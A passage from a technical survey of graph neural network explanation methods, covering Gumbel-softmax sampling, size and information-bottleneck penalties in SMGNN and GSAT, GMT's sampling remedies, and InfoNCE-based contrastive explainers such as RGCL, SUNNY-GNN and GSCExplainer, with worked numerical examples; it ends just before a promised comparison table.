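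The Gumbel-softmax trick, which PGExplainer also uses, restores the gradient in two moves. The first is to separate the randomness from the network. Let $\omega = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, draw a number $\epsilon$ evenly between 0 and 1, and keep the edge if

$$\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega > 0$$

For $p = 0.75$, this holds whenever $\epsilon$ is above 0.25, so the edge is kept three-quarters of the time, matching $p$. Since $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on the network, the only remaining obstacle is the hard cut-off at zero. The second move replaces this cut-off with PGExplainer's smooth formula, which gives the edge a weight $\hat{e}$ between 0 and 1. The weight changes with $\omega$ at a rate of $\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.

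With $p = 0.75$ and a draw of $\epsilon = 0.4$, a temperature of 1 gives a weight of 0.67 and a slope of 0.22. A temperature of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.999, which is almost a real edge, but the slope falls to 0.01. So the closer the samples get to real subgraphs, the less most draws teach the extractor. (The name comes from the noise term, which has the same distribution as the difference between two draws from a Gumbel distribution. For two options, a softmax is the same as a sigmoid.)

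Most of these models stop sampling once training ends. Tai and colleagues point out that the models then use the scores directly as soft weights, which is more stable but gives the classifier different inputs from those it received in training.

### Fixed ratios and size penalties

Nothing so far stops the extractor from giving every edge a score of 1. The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed proportion of edges, such as the top 30%. In nitrobenzene, this keeps three bonds, the right number for the nitro group. Dinitrobenzene has two nitro groups and twelve bonds, so the same rule keeps four bonds, although six are relevant. In a molecule with thirty bonds and one nitro group, the rule keeps nine, at least six of them irrelevant.

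A size penalty lets the number vary. In the version of SMGNN that Tai and colleagues test, the training loss is

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_i p_i$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $p_i$ is the score of edge $i$. The original SMGNN also penalises scores near 0.5, and it switches the penalties on only after ten passes over the training data. Every edge has the same price, $\beta/|E|$, and it is worth keeping only if losing it would raise the cross-entropy by more than that. Edges that don't help the prediction should therefore end up at 0.

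Tai and colleagues observed the loss of accuracy under strong penalties in this model, on BA-2Motifs. Accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 81% at $\beta = 1$. They attribute the fall to a budget too tight for the model to meet while still predicting well.

The accuracy lost at $\beta = 1$ probably comes from training that goes wrong. For example, the penalty may push down the scores of useful edges before the classifier has learned to use them. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would still classify every graph correctly. With two equally common classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy of about 0.69. Keeping every edge adds 1 to the loss, so a rationale that makes the prediction certain gives a lower loss than guessing if it has less than 69% of the edges, and a house or ring is much smaller than that.

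In the same paper, ten SMGNN models trained with different random seeds had an average accuracy of 95.5% on this dataset, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Nine nearly perfect models and one at about 58% would give those figures. Yet the extractors' average AUC was 99.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so every extractor ranked the motif's edges well above the others. Tai and colleagues then froze the extractors, made a small correction to the scores, and trained only the classifiers for ten more passes. All ten models reached 100% accuracy. A self-explaining GNN can therefore have low accuracy because its classifier is poor, even when its extractor is good.

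A penalty that is too weak also causes problems. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that weak limits make rationales differ between random seeds.

### GSAT: a limit on information

GSAT limits how much the rationale reveals about the graph. This is an application of the information bottleneck, the principle that a model should compress its input and keep only what helps to predict the output. For a rationale $R$, the quantity to limit is

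$$I(R;G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R)}\right]$$

The numerator is easy to compute, because it is the probability that the extractor's coin flips produce $R$ from this graph. The denominator is the overall probability of getting $R$ across all graphs, which nobody can compute in practice.

Miao and colleagues replace $P(R)$ with a simpler distribution $Q(R)$. The replacement can only make the result larger. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $P(R)$ and $Q(R)$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. So

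$$I(R;G) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(R \mid G)\,\|\,Q(R)\big)\big]$$

and training can reduce the right-hand side instead. A similar bound turns the other half of the objective, the information about the label, into ordinary cross-entropy.

For $Q$, Miao and colleagues keep each edge with the same probability $r$, whatever the graph looks like. An edge has only two outcomes. The extractor keeps it with probability $p$, where $Q$ has $r$, and drops it with probability $1-p$, where $Q$ has $1-r$. Because the coin flips are independent, the divergence for the whole graph is a sum over its edges, plus a constant that training can't change:

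$$\sum_i \left[p_i \log\frac{p_i}{r} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-r}\right]$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the two terms are $0.9\log 1.8 = 0.53$ and $0.1\log 0.2 = -0.16$, which add up to 0.37 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The table shows the penalty for one edge at several scores, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Score $p$ | Cost with $r = 0.5$ | Cost with $r = 0.7$ |
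|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The penalty is lowest at a score of $r$, so the scores of edges that don't affect the prediction drift towards $r$ rather than 0. With GSAT's default of $r = 0.7$, the penalty for fully dropping an edge is more than three times the penalty for fully keeping it.

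Sampling pushes the scores of useful edges away from $r$. If the nitro group's three bonds each have a score of 0.7, all three appear together in only 34% of draws, so the classifier often has to predict without the complete group. Raising the scores to 0.95 increases this to 86% and adds a total penalty of 0.60 nats. Training raises the scores if the improvement in predictions outweighs the penalty.

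Readers need to know $r$ to interpret GSAT's scores. When $r = 0.7$, a ring bond with a score of 0.7 has been marked as neither important nor unimportant, even though the score seems high. A cut-off of 0.5 would then keep the whole molecule. Miao and colleagues instead rank the edges and take those at the top, so the user still has to choose how many to show.

### Does GSAT really predict from its rationale?

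The same drift weakens the claim that GSAT predicts only from the part it selects. An edge with a score of 0.7 survives most draws in training and carries 70% of its message afterwards. A zero penalty in the table means that the extractor has added no information to the constant, but the surviving edges still reveal much of the graph. In experiments by Tai and colleagues, GSAT's average edge score was 74% on BA-2Motifs and 44% on Mutagenicity, the set of 4,337 molecules, where SMGNN's average was 20%. GSAT's classifier depends most on the top-ranked edges, but it also receives much of the rest of the graph.

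Miao and colleagues do prove that the ideal objective, without the approximations, picks out the right subgraph under certain conditions. Suppose a subgraph $R^*$ determines the label, apart from random noise unrelated to the graph. With some algebra, maximising $I(R;Y) - \beta I(R;G)$ becomes the same as minimising

$$(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid R) + \beta\,I(G;R \mid Y)$$

for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The first term is what the graph can still reveal about the label once the rationale is known. The second is what the rationale reveals about the graph beyond the label. Neither can be negative, and both are zero for $R^*$, so no other choice can do better.

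The second term is zero only if each label goes with a single pattern. This is true of BA-2Motifs, where one class has a house and the other a ring, but not of molecules if either a nitro or an amino group can make them mutagenic, because the rationale then shows which group is present.

Miao and colleagues present the information limit as an alternative to assumptions about size. Azzolin and colleagues show that the difference disappears in an idealised case where the classifier is always right and every score has settled, at 1 for edges in the rationale and at the resting value $r$ for other edges. GSAT's penalty is then $\log(1/r)$ for each edge in the rationale, or 0.36 nats when $r = 0.7$. SMGNN's penalty is also proportional to the number of edges, so both losses are lowest for the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction.

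The smallest subgraph works well as a rationale when the label depends on whether a motif is present, but it can be uninformative for other rules. For example, one classifier might output "positive" if a graph contains any edge, and another if no node is isolated. Given a triangle, the smallest rationale for either classifier is a single edge, which doesn't show which rule the classifier uses.

If the two penalties have the same ideal solution, any advantage of GSAT must arise during training, and the experiments do show an advantage. Many of them use Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset with three classes. Each graph contains a motif that determines its class, attached to a base graph. In the training set, each motif appears with a particular type of base graph with probability $b$. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random. At $b = 0.5$, Miao and colleagues replaced GSAT's penalty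 with a size penalty and tried strengths from 0.00001 to 1. The original penalty gave consistently better rationales and usually worked best with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.9.

They also tested the parts of GSAT separately. With a graph isomorphism network (GIN) as the encoder and $b = 0.5$, the AUC was 79.8% for the full model, 66.0% without the penalty, 59.6% without sampling and 63.4% without either. The penalty alone did not help, probably because it pulls the weights towards 0.7 without hiding any edges from the classifier. With PNA, an encoder that combines several ways of adding up messages, the four figures were much closer, between 78.7% and 83.3%, so sampling seems to matter less when the encoder is stronger.

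An earlier model called IB-subgraph has a similar objective but doesn't sample its rationales. The information a rationale $R$ carries about the graph $G$ is $I(R;G) = H(R) - H(R \mid G)$. In IB-subgraph the graph fully determines the rationale, so the second term is zero and the model can limit information only by reducing the variety of its rationales, which favours small ones. GSAT can also limit information by adding noise, which raises the second term. On MNIST-75sp, the digit graphs whose rationales vary in size, IB-subgraph identified rationales with an AUC of 51%, about the same as guessing, while GSAT reached 83%. GSAT's classification accuracy there was 96.2%, against 95.7% for a plain GIN, so selecting a rationale didn't reduce accuracy.

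### One weighted graph or many sampled ones

Chen and colleagues object that these models average before they classify. If the scores are probabilities, they describe many possible subgraphs. The natural way to predict is to classify each subgraph and average the results, weighted by the subgraphs' probabilities, which gives $\mathbb{E}[g(R)]$. Existing models instead average the subgraphs into a single softly weighted graph and classify that, which gives $g(\mathbb{E}[R])$.

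The two are equal if $g$ is linear in the edge weights, but a GNN with more than one layer isn't. In two layers, information can travel from a node to its neighbour and back, crossing the same edge twice. If the edge has a soft weight of 0.5, the signal is halved twice and 25% of it returns. With sampling, the edge is present in half of the draws and the full signal returns in those, so the average is 50%. Chen and colleagues prove that this mismatch always occurs in a linear GNN with two or more layers, and they report that the error can be larger in more complicated GNNs.

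Non-linear steps can add to the error. Take three edges with a score of 0.6 each, and a classifier that outputs 1 if the total weight is at least 1.5 and 0 otherwise. The soft graph has a total weight of 1.8, so the output is 1. A sampled graph needs at least two of the three edges to reach 1.5, which happens 65% of the time, so the average output is 0.65. The extractor therefore learns from an output that is wrongly certain.

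This account fits GSAT's predictions after training better than it fits the training itself. GSAT does sample during training, but it computes the loss on one noisy draw at a time, while Chen and colleagues average the predictions before computing the loss. Suppose two equally likely subgraphs lead to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the true label. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. The average of the two separate losses is 1.20, so GSAT's method penalizes an unlucky draw more heavily.

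They propose two remedies, both called GMT. **GMT-lin** applies the edge weights in only one layer of message passing, so no weight is multiplied by itself. It is simple and takes little compute, but the other layers pass messages along every edge, including low-scoring ones, so its classifier is even less confined to the rationale than GSAT's.

**GMT-sam** draws multiple hard subgraphs, classifies each one and averages the predictions. It uses Gumbel-softmax and a straight-through estimator to train the extractor. Chen and colleagues then freeze the extractor and train a new classifier that needs only one pass, so predictions are about as fast as GSAT's. Training is slower, taking around six hours on MNIST-75sp, and they expect this to be a problem for graphs with millions of nodes.

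The table gives the AUC and then the accuracy, in per cent, with a GIN encoder. Guessing on Spurious-Motif would be 33% accurate.

| Dataset | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | 80.5 / 96.2 | 83.0 / 96.0 | 86.5 / 96.5 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.5$ | 74.5 / 47.5 | 76.1 / 47.7 | 85.5 / 60.1 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.7$ | 73.0 / 43.6 | 76.5 / 53.1 | 84.7 / 54.3 |
| Spurious-Motif, $b = 0.9$ | 65.3 / 45.4 | 80.6 / 46.2 | 73.5 / 55.8 |

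GMT-sam beats GSAT in every row, but the margin depends on which GSAT results one uses. At $b = 0.9$, Miao and colleagues reported an AUC of 72.0% for GSAT, while Chen and colleagues got 65.3%. When Miao and colleagues started GSAT from an already trained GNN, its AUC was between 83.6% and 85.6% on all three versions of Spurious-Motif, as good as GMT-sam's or better. Its accuracy was only 40% to 47%, however, so GMT-sam still predicts clearly more accurately.

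Most of that lead comes from the new classifier. Before retraining, GMT-sam's accuracy at $b = 0.5$ was 46.9%, slightly below GSAT's 47.5%. Retraining raised it to 60.1%. The same retraining did not help GSAT, whose accuracy fell to 46.5%, so the new classifier helps only if the extractor is good enough. The new classifier also predicts in a single pass, without averaging over sampled subgraphs. The mismatch that Chen and colleagues describe seems to be harmful while the extractor is learning and to matter much less once the scores are good.

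Chen and colleagues also tested how much the predictions depend on the learned scores by replacing them with random ones of the same average and spread. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a model that averages over 10 or 100 subgraphs. They take this as a sign that GSAT's rationales are less faithful, since a prediction that depends on a rationale should change when the rationale does. GSAT's high resting score would also make its predictions less sensitive, because a classifier that receives most of the graph anyway depends less on the exact scores.

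## Using a contrastive loss to separate key nodes from the rest

GSAT and GMT learn which edges to keep from one label per graph, which provides little information about many edges. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, so there are 512 possible selections, but only one label, "mutagenic". As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives this label a probability of 0.98 from the nitro group alone, 0.98 from the nitro group plus two ring bonds, and 0.97 from the ring alone. The cross-entropy losses are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, so training would barely distinguish between the three rationales. The gradients would also be small because the prediction is already right. A size penalty would favour the nitro group, but only because it has fewer bonds than the ring.

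Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Segmentation and Contrastive Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, use a similar example to motivate their post-hoc method, GSCExplainer. Carbon rings and nitro groups often occur together in mutagenicity data, so an explainer that selects the ring may reproduce the GNN's prediction even though the GNN used the nitro group. They assume that the nitro group is the true explanation. If the GNN had learned to rely on rings, the ring would be the faithful explanation.

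Training on the label alone also doesn't directly encourage a rationale to be both sufficient and necessary. *Self-Interpretable Graph Learning with Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* (Deng and Shen, 2024) gives the example of a coauthor network in which a GNN has to predict one author's research area. The author works in machine learning and forms a triangle with two colleagues from the same group. A rationale that adds two edges to database researchers to this triangle is sufficient, but the extra edges may mislead the classifier. If the rationale contains only part of the triangle, it is necessary but doesn't show the whole group.

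A contrastive loss trains the model on comparisons between graphs as well as on the label. The method makes several versions of a graph and trains the model to give similar vectors to versions that share the important evidence and different vectors to versions that don't. One graph can supply many such comparisons. Because nobody knows in advance which parts are important, the method has to use its current scores to decide which versions should be similar.

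### InfoNCE

The three designs covered here, RGCL, SUNNY-GNN and GSCExplainer, all use variants of a loss called InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced this loss to train a network to pick the real continuation of an input, such as a speech recording, from a set of candidates. The input is the anchor, the correct candidate is the positive, and the other candidates are negatives. InfoNCE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for picking the correct candidate.

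The original version had no temperature. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives the form now in common use:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, $s_k$ is the similarity between the anchor and negative $k$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, separate from the one in the Gumbel-softmax trick. The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

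With a single negative of similarity $s_-$, the formula simplifies to

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{(s_- - s_+)/\tau}\big)$$

so only the gap between the two similarities matters. Take an invented case in which the anchor is a rationale, the positive is another version of the same rationale, and the negative is the complement. The positive similarity is 0.9, the complement similarity is 0.6, and the temperature is 0.1. The gap divided by the temperature is −3, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-3})$, or about 0.05. If the complement similarity rises to 0.85, the loss rises to about 0.47. If both similarities were equal, the model could only guess, and the loss would be $\log 2$, or 0.69.

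Van den Oord and colleagues also link the loss to mutual information. With $N$ candidates, the anchor and the positive share at least $\log N - L$ nats of information, where $L$ is the average loss. For two candidates and an average loss of 0.05, that is at least 0.64 nats. This information may be unrelated to the label. The bound also assumes that the negatives are independent random draws, but a complement from the anchor's own graph is not independent of the anchor. When a method uses such complements as negatives, the loss still rewards a difference between the two vectors, but it no longer guarantees a minimum amount of shared information.

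### What the temperature does

At a temperature of 0.5, the same two cases give losses of about 0.44 and 0.64. The table also shows the slope, which is how fast the loss rises with the complement similarity.

| Complement similarity | Loss, $\tau = 0.1$ | Slope, $\tau = 0.1$ | Loss, $\tau = 0.5$ | Slope, $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.47 | 3.78 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

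At the lower temperature, a complement that is already fairly different from the rationale has little effect on the loss, while one that is nearly the same has eight times the effect. This difference is much smaller at the higher temperature.

The same thing happens when one anchor has several negatives. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) work out the gradients and find that the pull towards the positive always equals the total push away from the negatives. Each negative's share of that push is

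$$\frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

If two negatives have similarities of 0.85 and 0.6, the more similar one receives 92% of the push at a temperature of 0.1, but only 62% at 0.5. The loss pushes away only the most similar negative as the temperature approaches zero, and pushes all negatives equally as it becomes very large. Wang and Liu found that an image model learned nothing useful in the low-temperature limit, and learned worse features in the high-temperature limit than with the ordinary loss.

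Wang and Liu also warn that the nearest negative may really be similar to the example it is compared with. Two photographs of the same kind of animal should have similar vectors, but a low temperature makes the loss push such pairs apart most strongly. In a graph dataset, the nearest negative could be another molecule with the same nitro group.

The best temperature also depends on the number of negatives. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives an example where the positive has similarity $C$ and each negative has similarity $-C$. At a temperature of 0.25, the gradient with one negative falls to 0.003 as $C$ approaches its ideal value of 1. With 15 negatives, the gradient is still 0.04, about 15 times as large. A temperature that works for one design may therefore not work for another that makes more negatives from each graph.

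### From the loss back to the scores

The contrastive loss can improve a selection only if its gradient passes back through the similarities and the vectors to the importance scores. As with a classification loss, the gradient can pass through soft weights but not through a hard cut.

*Augment to Interpret* (Scafarto, Ciortan and colleagues, 2023) presents INGENIOUS, a self-explaining model that learns without labels. The model uses the Gumbel trick to turn each edge's score into a random weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It draws two sets of weights to make a positive pair, then makes the negative simply by giving each edge the weight $1-w$, where $w$ comes from the first set. An edge with a weight of 0.7 in the rationale has a weight of 0.3 in the negative. Raising the edge's score strengthens it in the rationale and weakens it in the negative, so the gradient reaches the score through both graphs.

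Suppose that raising one ring bond's score by 0.01 raises the similarity between the rationale and its complement by 0.002 and leaves the positive pair's similarity unchanged. If that similarity between rationale and complement is 0.85 and the temperature is 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.008, so gradient descent lowers the bond's score. If the similarity is 0.6 instead, the loss rises by only 0.001, and gradient descent lowers the score much less.

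The gradient of the contrastive loss adjusts both the extractor's scores and the GNN that computes the vectors. The loss can fall because the extractor selects better edges, or because the GNN learns to give more distinct vectors to the same two parts. A low contrastive loss therefore does not show that the selection is right.

### RGCL: two rationales and a complement

Rationale-aware Graph Contrastive Learning, or RGCL, trains a GNN on unlabelled graphs before someone fine-tunes it for a particular task. Earlier methods of this kind made positive pairs by deleting random nodes from a graph, which can destroy the part that matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning*, instead learn which nodes to keep:

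1. A small GNN gives each node $v$ a score $p_v$.
2. The method samples two rationales, favouring nodes with high scores, and keeps the edges between the sampled nodes.
3. It samples one complement in the same way, but uses $1-p_v$ instead of $p_v$.
4. The main GNN computes node vectors for each of the three subgraphs, multiplies them by $p_v$ in the rationales and $1-p_v$ in the complement, and pools them.
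5. A further network converts each pooled vector into a vector of length 1, so that the product of two vectors is their cosine similarity.

What Li and colleagues call the complement overlaps with the rationale. All three samples contain the same proportion of the nodes, with about 80% recommended because much smaller subgraphs differ too much from whole graphs. In a graph with ten nodes, the rationale and the complement have eight nodes each, so they share at least six. They differ mainly in their weights. A node with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much in the rationale as in the complement.

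The training loss has two parts. Li and colleagues call the first the sufficiency loss:

$$\ell_{\text{su}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_1 \cdot r_2/\tau}}{\sum_{r^-} e^{r_1 \cdot r^-/\tau}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the vectors of the graph's two rationales, and the sum covers the rationales of all the other graphs in the batch. The independence loss uses complements as negatives:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_1 \cdot r_2/\tau}}{e^{r_1 \cdot r_2/\tau} + \sum_{c} e^{r_1 \cdot c/\tau}}$$

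This sum covers every complement in the batch, including the graph's own. In a batch of 256 graphs, each anchor has 510 negatives in the sufficiency loss and 256 in the independence loss. Only one of those 256 comes from the anchor's own graph. The total loss is $\ell_{\text{su}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{in}}$. Li and colleagues suggest 0.1 for $\lambda$ and about 0.1 for the temperature.

The gradient reaches the scores through step 4. With average pooling over $n$ sampled nodes, and with $h_v$ for a node's vector, the pooled vectors are

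$$x_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in R} p_v h_v \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v \in C} (1-p_v) h_v$$

A small increase in the score $p_v$ moves the rationale's vector in the direction of $h_v$ and the complement's vector in the opposite direction. If this makes the rationale easier to tell from the complements, training raises $p_v$. The score also sets the probability of sampling the node, but in these formulas no gradient flows through the sampling step. The gradient therefore measures the effect of giving a sampled node more weight, but does not directly measure the effect of leaving the node out.

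Because there are no labels, "sufficient" here means that a rationale identifies its own graph among the others, and the loss rewards this whether or not the rationale would predict any property. This can conflict with finding the cause of mutagenicity. If the rationales of many molecules in a batch contain a nitro group and little else, their vectors will be similar and the sufficiency loss will be high. Selecting an unusual side chain could lower it. Li and colleagues leave for future work fine-tuning the extractor to find patterns shared by a whole class.

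After pre-training, RGCL switches off the extractor and fine-tunes the main GNN on whole graphs. Even a good RGCL rationale therefore explains how the GNN told graphs apart during pre-training, not why the finished classifier made a particular prediction.

### When the denominator omits the positive pair

RGCL's independence loss follows the standard formula, but its sufficiency loss leaves the positive pair out of the denominator. With a single negative, the loss is then simply

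$$\frac{s_- - s_+}{\tau}$$

In the invented example with a temperature of 0.1, the loss is −3 when the complement similarity is 0.6 and −0.5 when it is 0.85. A negative loss is valid here, but its size doesn't mean the same thing as in InfoNCE, where the lowest possible loss is zero.

The gradients change too. In *Decoupled Contrastive Learning*, Yeh, Hong and colleagues (2021) show that every gradient in standard InfoNCE contains the factor

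$$q = 1 - \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong candidates. It is 0.05 in the easier case and 0.38 in the harder one, so training slows down as the model gets better at picking the positive. Leaving the positive pair out of the denominator replaces $q$ with 1, which raises the slope from 0.47 and 3.78 to 10 in both cases.

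Yeh and colleagues make this change on purpose, because $q$ tends to be small when there are few negatives. In their image experiments with batches of 256, it raised the accuracy of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, from 61.8% to 65.9%. The benefit is less clear for selecting a rationale. Once the rationale differs clearly from the negatives, standard InfoNCE mostly stops changing the scores, while the modified version keeps changing them. With hundreds of negatives, $q$ is often close to 1, so the choice may make little difference to RGCL.

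Li and colleagues don't explain why only one of their two losses has the omission. *Quantum Rationale-Aware Graph Contrastive Learning for Jet Discrimination* (2024), which applies the same kinds of rationale and complement views to particle physics, describes both losses in the standard form. Comparing reported loss values requires knowing which formula the code uses.

### SUNNY-GNN: adding and removing edges

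SUNNY-GNN is a self-explaining model that uses labels, and its contrastive loss targets sufficiency and necessity separately. Deng and Shen apply it to single nodes, such as the author in the coauthor network. With a two-layer GNN, only edges within two steps of the target node can affect the prediction, so the model scores only those. The scoring network takes the vectors of the target node and the edge's two end nodes, because the same edge may matter for one author but not another.

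The anchor is the current rationale. The model makes positives by adding edges from the complement and negatives by removing some of the rationale's own edges. In the coauthor example, a positive might include an extra edge to one of the database researchers, and a negative might lack an edge of the triangle.

Deng and Shen reason that if the rationale lacks important evidence, adding the right edge will change its vector, so pulling together the vectors from before and after the addition trains the extractor to include that evidence. They also reason that removing an irrelevant edge will hardly change the vector, so pushing apart the vectors from before and after the removal trains the extractor to select edges whose removal matters.

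Very easy comparisons would teach the model little, so Deng and Shen choose edges partly by their distance $d$ from the target node. The chance of picking an edge is proportional to its importance score times a distance weight:

$$\delta^+ = 1 - \alpha e^{d} \ \text{ for adding,} \qquad \delta^- = \alpha e^{d} \ \text{ for removing}$$

With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.1, an edge that ends at the target has weights of 0.73 for adding and 0.27 for removing. An edge one step further away has 0.26 and 0.74. Adding a nearby edge usually changes the target's vector a lot, which makes the positive hard to pull in. Removing a distant edge changes it little, which makes the negative hard to push away. (For two layers, $\alpha$ has to stay below about 0.135, or the weight for adding distant edges becomes negative.)

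Some of these comparisons will be wrong. An edge to a database researcher may make the author look like one too, and removing an irrelevant edge should not change the vector at all. The model therefore gives each positive a confidence weight $\eta^+$, which is higher if the classifier still assigns a high probability to the true label. Each negative has a weight $\eta^-$, which is higher if the probability is low. With $z$ for the vector of the rationale, the loss is the average over the positives $i$ of

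$$-\log \frac{\eta_i^+ e^{z \cdot z_i^+/\tau}}{\sum_j \eta_j^+ e^{z \cdot z_j^+/\tau} + \sum_k \eta_k^- e^{z \cdot z_k^-/\tau}}$$

In the published formula, the weights work as intended only for negatives, where an unreliable negative gets a smaller share of the push. For positives, the weight in the numerator is inside the logarithm, so it only adds a separate term, $-\log \eta_i^+$, and doesn't change the pull on the vectors. The weight in the denominator changes the pull in the wrong direction.

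Suppose two positives each have a similarity of 0.9 to the rationale, with confidence weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the negatives are too far away to matter. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to similarity is +3 for the reliable positive and −3 for the unreliable one, so training would push the reliable one away from the rationale and pull the unreliable one closer. The separate term may partly compensate if the gradient also passes through the weights, because it rewards a higher probability for the true label on every positive.

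Because the denominator includes all the positives, raising one positive's score also increases the loss terms for the others. With three positives, the average loss can't fall below $\log 3$, or 1.10, however well the model separates them from the negatives. Standard InfoNCE avoids this by using one positive per question.

Training uses soft masks throughout, so gradients can reach the scores. It also creates the positives and negatives by raising or lowering edge weights instead of cutting edges. The total loss is the prediction loss plus 0.01 times the contrastive loss, which uses a temperature of 0.1, so the label still has most of the influence. The model samples a fixed proportion of edges to show as the explanation only after training.

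### GSCExplainer: perturbing one side at a time

GSCExplainer scores edges from the vectors of their end nodes, as PGExplainer does. It keeps the top $K$ edges as the rationale and treats the rest as the complement. It then makes two kinds of altered graph:

- a positive contains the whole rationale and a complement with some edges randomly removed;
- a negative contains the whole complement and a rationale with some edges randomly removed.

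If the rationale in nitrobenzene is the nitro group with its three bonds, a positive example might omit two ring bonds and a negative example might omit a nitrogen–oxygen bond. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) builds positive and negative examples in much the same way, but for a self-explaining model. SUNNY-GNN instead compares versions of the rationale without the rest of the graph.

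There are two positives, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and $m$ negatives, and the contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(P_1, P_2)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\text{sim}(P_1, N_i)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the graphs' vectors. The loss is low if damage to the complement leaves the vector much the same and damage to the rationale changes it.

The formula has no temperature, which is the same as setting it to 1. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so the loss pushes the nearest possible negative away at most 7.4 times as strongly as the farthest. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio could reach hundreds of millions. GSCExplainer therefore spreads the push over all the negatives instead of concentrating it on the hardest ones.

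The formula also omits the positive pair from the denominator, but this matters less here than in the example with one negative. If the positive similarity is 0.9 and six negatives each have a similarity of 0.6, $q$ is 0.82, so the omission makes the gradients only about 22% larger.

Top-$K$ selection blocks the gradient from reaching the scores, and Wang, Guo and colleagues don't say how they get around this. They could use a straight-through estimator or keep the scores as weights on the selected edges. If the method used only hard selection, the contrastive loss could still change the scores indirectly by training an encoder shared with the scoring network, but it would provide no direct signal about which edges to move into or out of the rationale.

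A second training loss is lower when the target GNN predicts the right class from the rationale alone. According to the formula, the right class is the graph's true class rather than the GNN's own prediction, so the rationale can support an answer that the GNN didn't give, as with SeeExplainer.

The contrastive loss appears to use vectors from the explainer's own three-layer encoder, passed through another network. If so, it measures whether damaging an edge changes the explainer's vector, and only the second loss uses the GNN being explained. The same damage could affect the explainer and the GNN differently, and the contrastive loss would not correct this.

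The meaning of $\alpha$ is also ambiguous. The formula for altering a graph keeps each edge with probability $\alpha$, but the discussion of the results describes $\alpha$ as the proportion of edges removed. The two readings agree at 0.5, but at 0.1 the first removes 90% of the edges and the second removes 10%.

### Comparisons between different graphs

Earlier contrastive explainers compared a graph with other graphs from the dataset. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) presents CoGE, which gives each node in the graph an adjustable weight and measures the distance to another graph by optimal transport, the lowest total cost of moving the weight from one graph's node vectors to the other's. It then adjusts the weights to bring the graph closer to the ten most similar graphs with a different label and further from the ten most similar with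 the same label. This lowers the weights of nodes typical of the graph's own class, so the low-weight nodes form the explanation. A third term in the loss keeps most weights near their starting values. CoGE doesn't use InfoNCE or train a scoring network. It runs the GNN only on complete graphs from the dataset, so it avoids the unfamiliar inputs that cause problems for most post-hoc methods.

ReFine, presented in *Towards Multi-Grained Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), trains a separate scoring network for each class. Its contrastive loss compares the softly weighted rationales of two graphs at a time, pulling their vectors together if the GNN predicts the same class for both and pushing them apart otherwise. The loss applies a softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, to each similarity separately, whereas InfoNCE scores each pair relative to others. The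 edge scores pass through the same smooth sampling as in PGExplainer, so the gradient can reach them. ReFine then adjusts the networks for the particular graph being explained, because a pattern typical of a class may be unimportant or even absent in a given graph of that class.

More recent work compares graphs in this way for other tasks. *NAEx* (2025) explains why a model matched a node in one network with a node in another, such as two accounts of the same person. It uses an InfoNCE-type loss to select edges that make the two nodes' rationales similar to each other and different from those of other nodes.

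*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates the rationale from the rest of the graph without using positives and negatives. It learns an order in which to build up the graph and uses persistent homology, which tracks how long features such as loops and connected pieces last as edges are added. The training objective rewards a lasting difference in shape between the rationale and the remaining edges.

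The table compares the four InfoNCE-type losses in RGCL, SUNNY-GNN and GSCExplainer.

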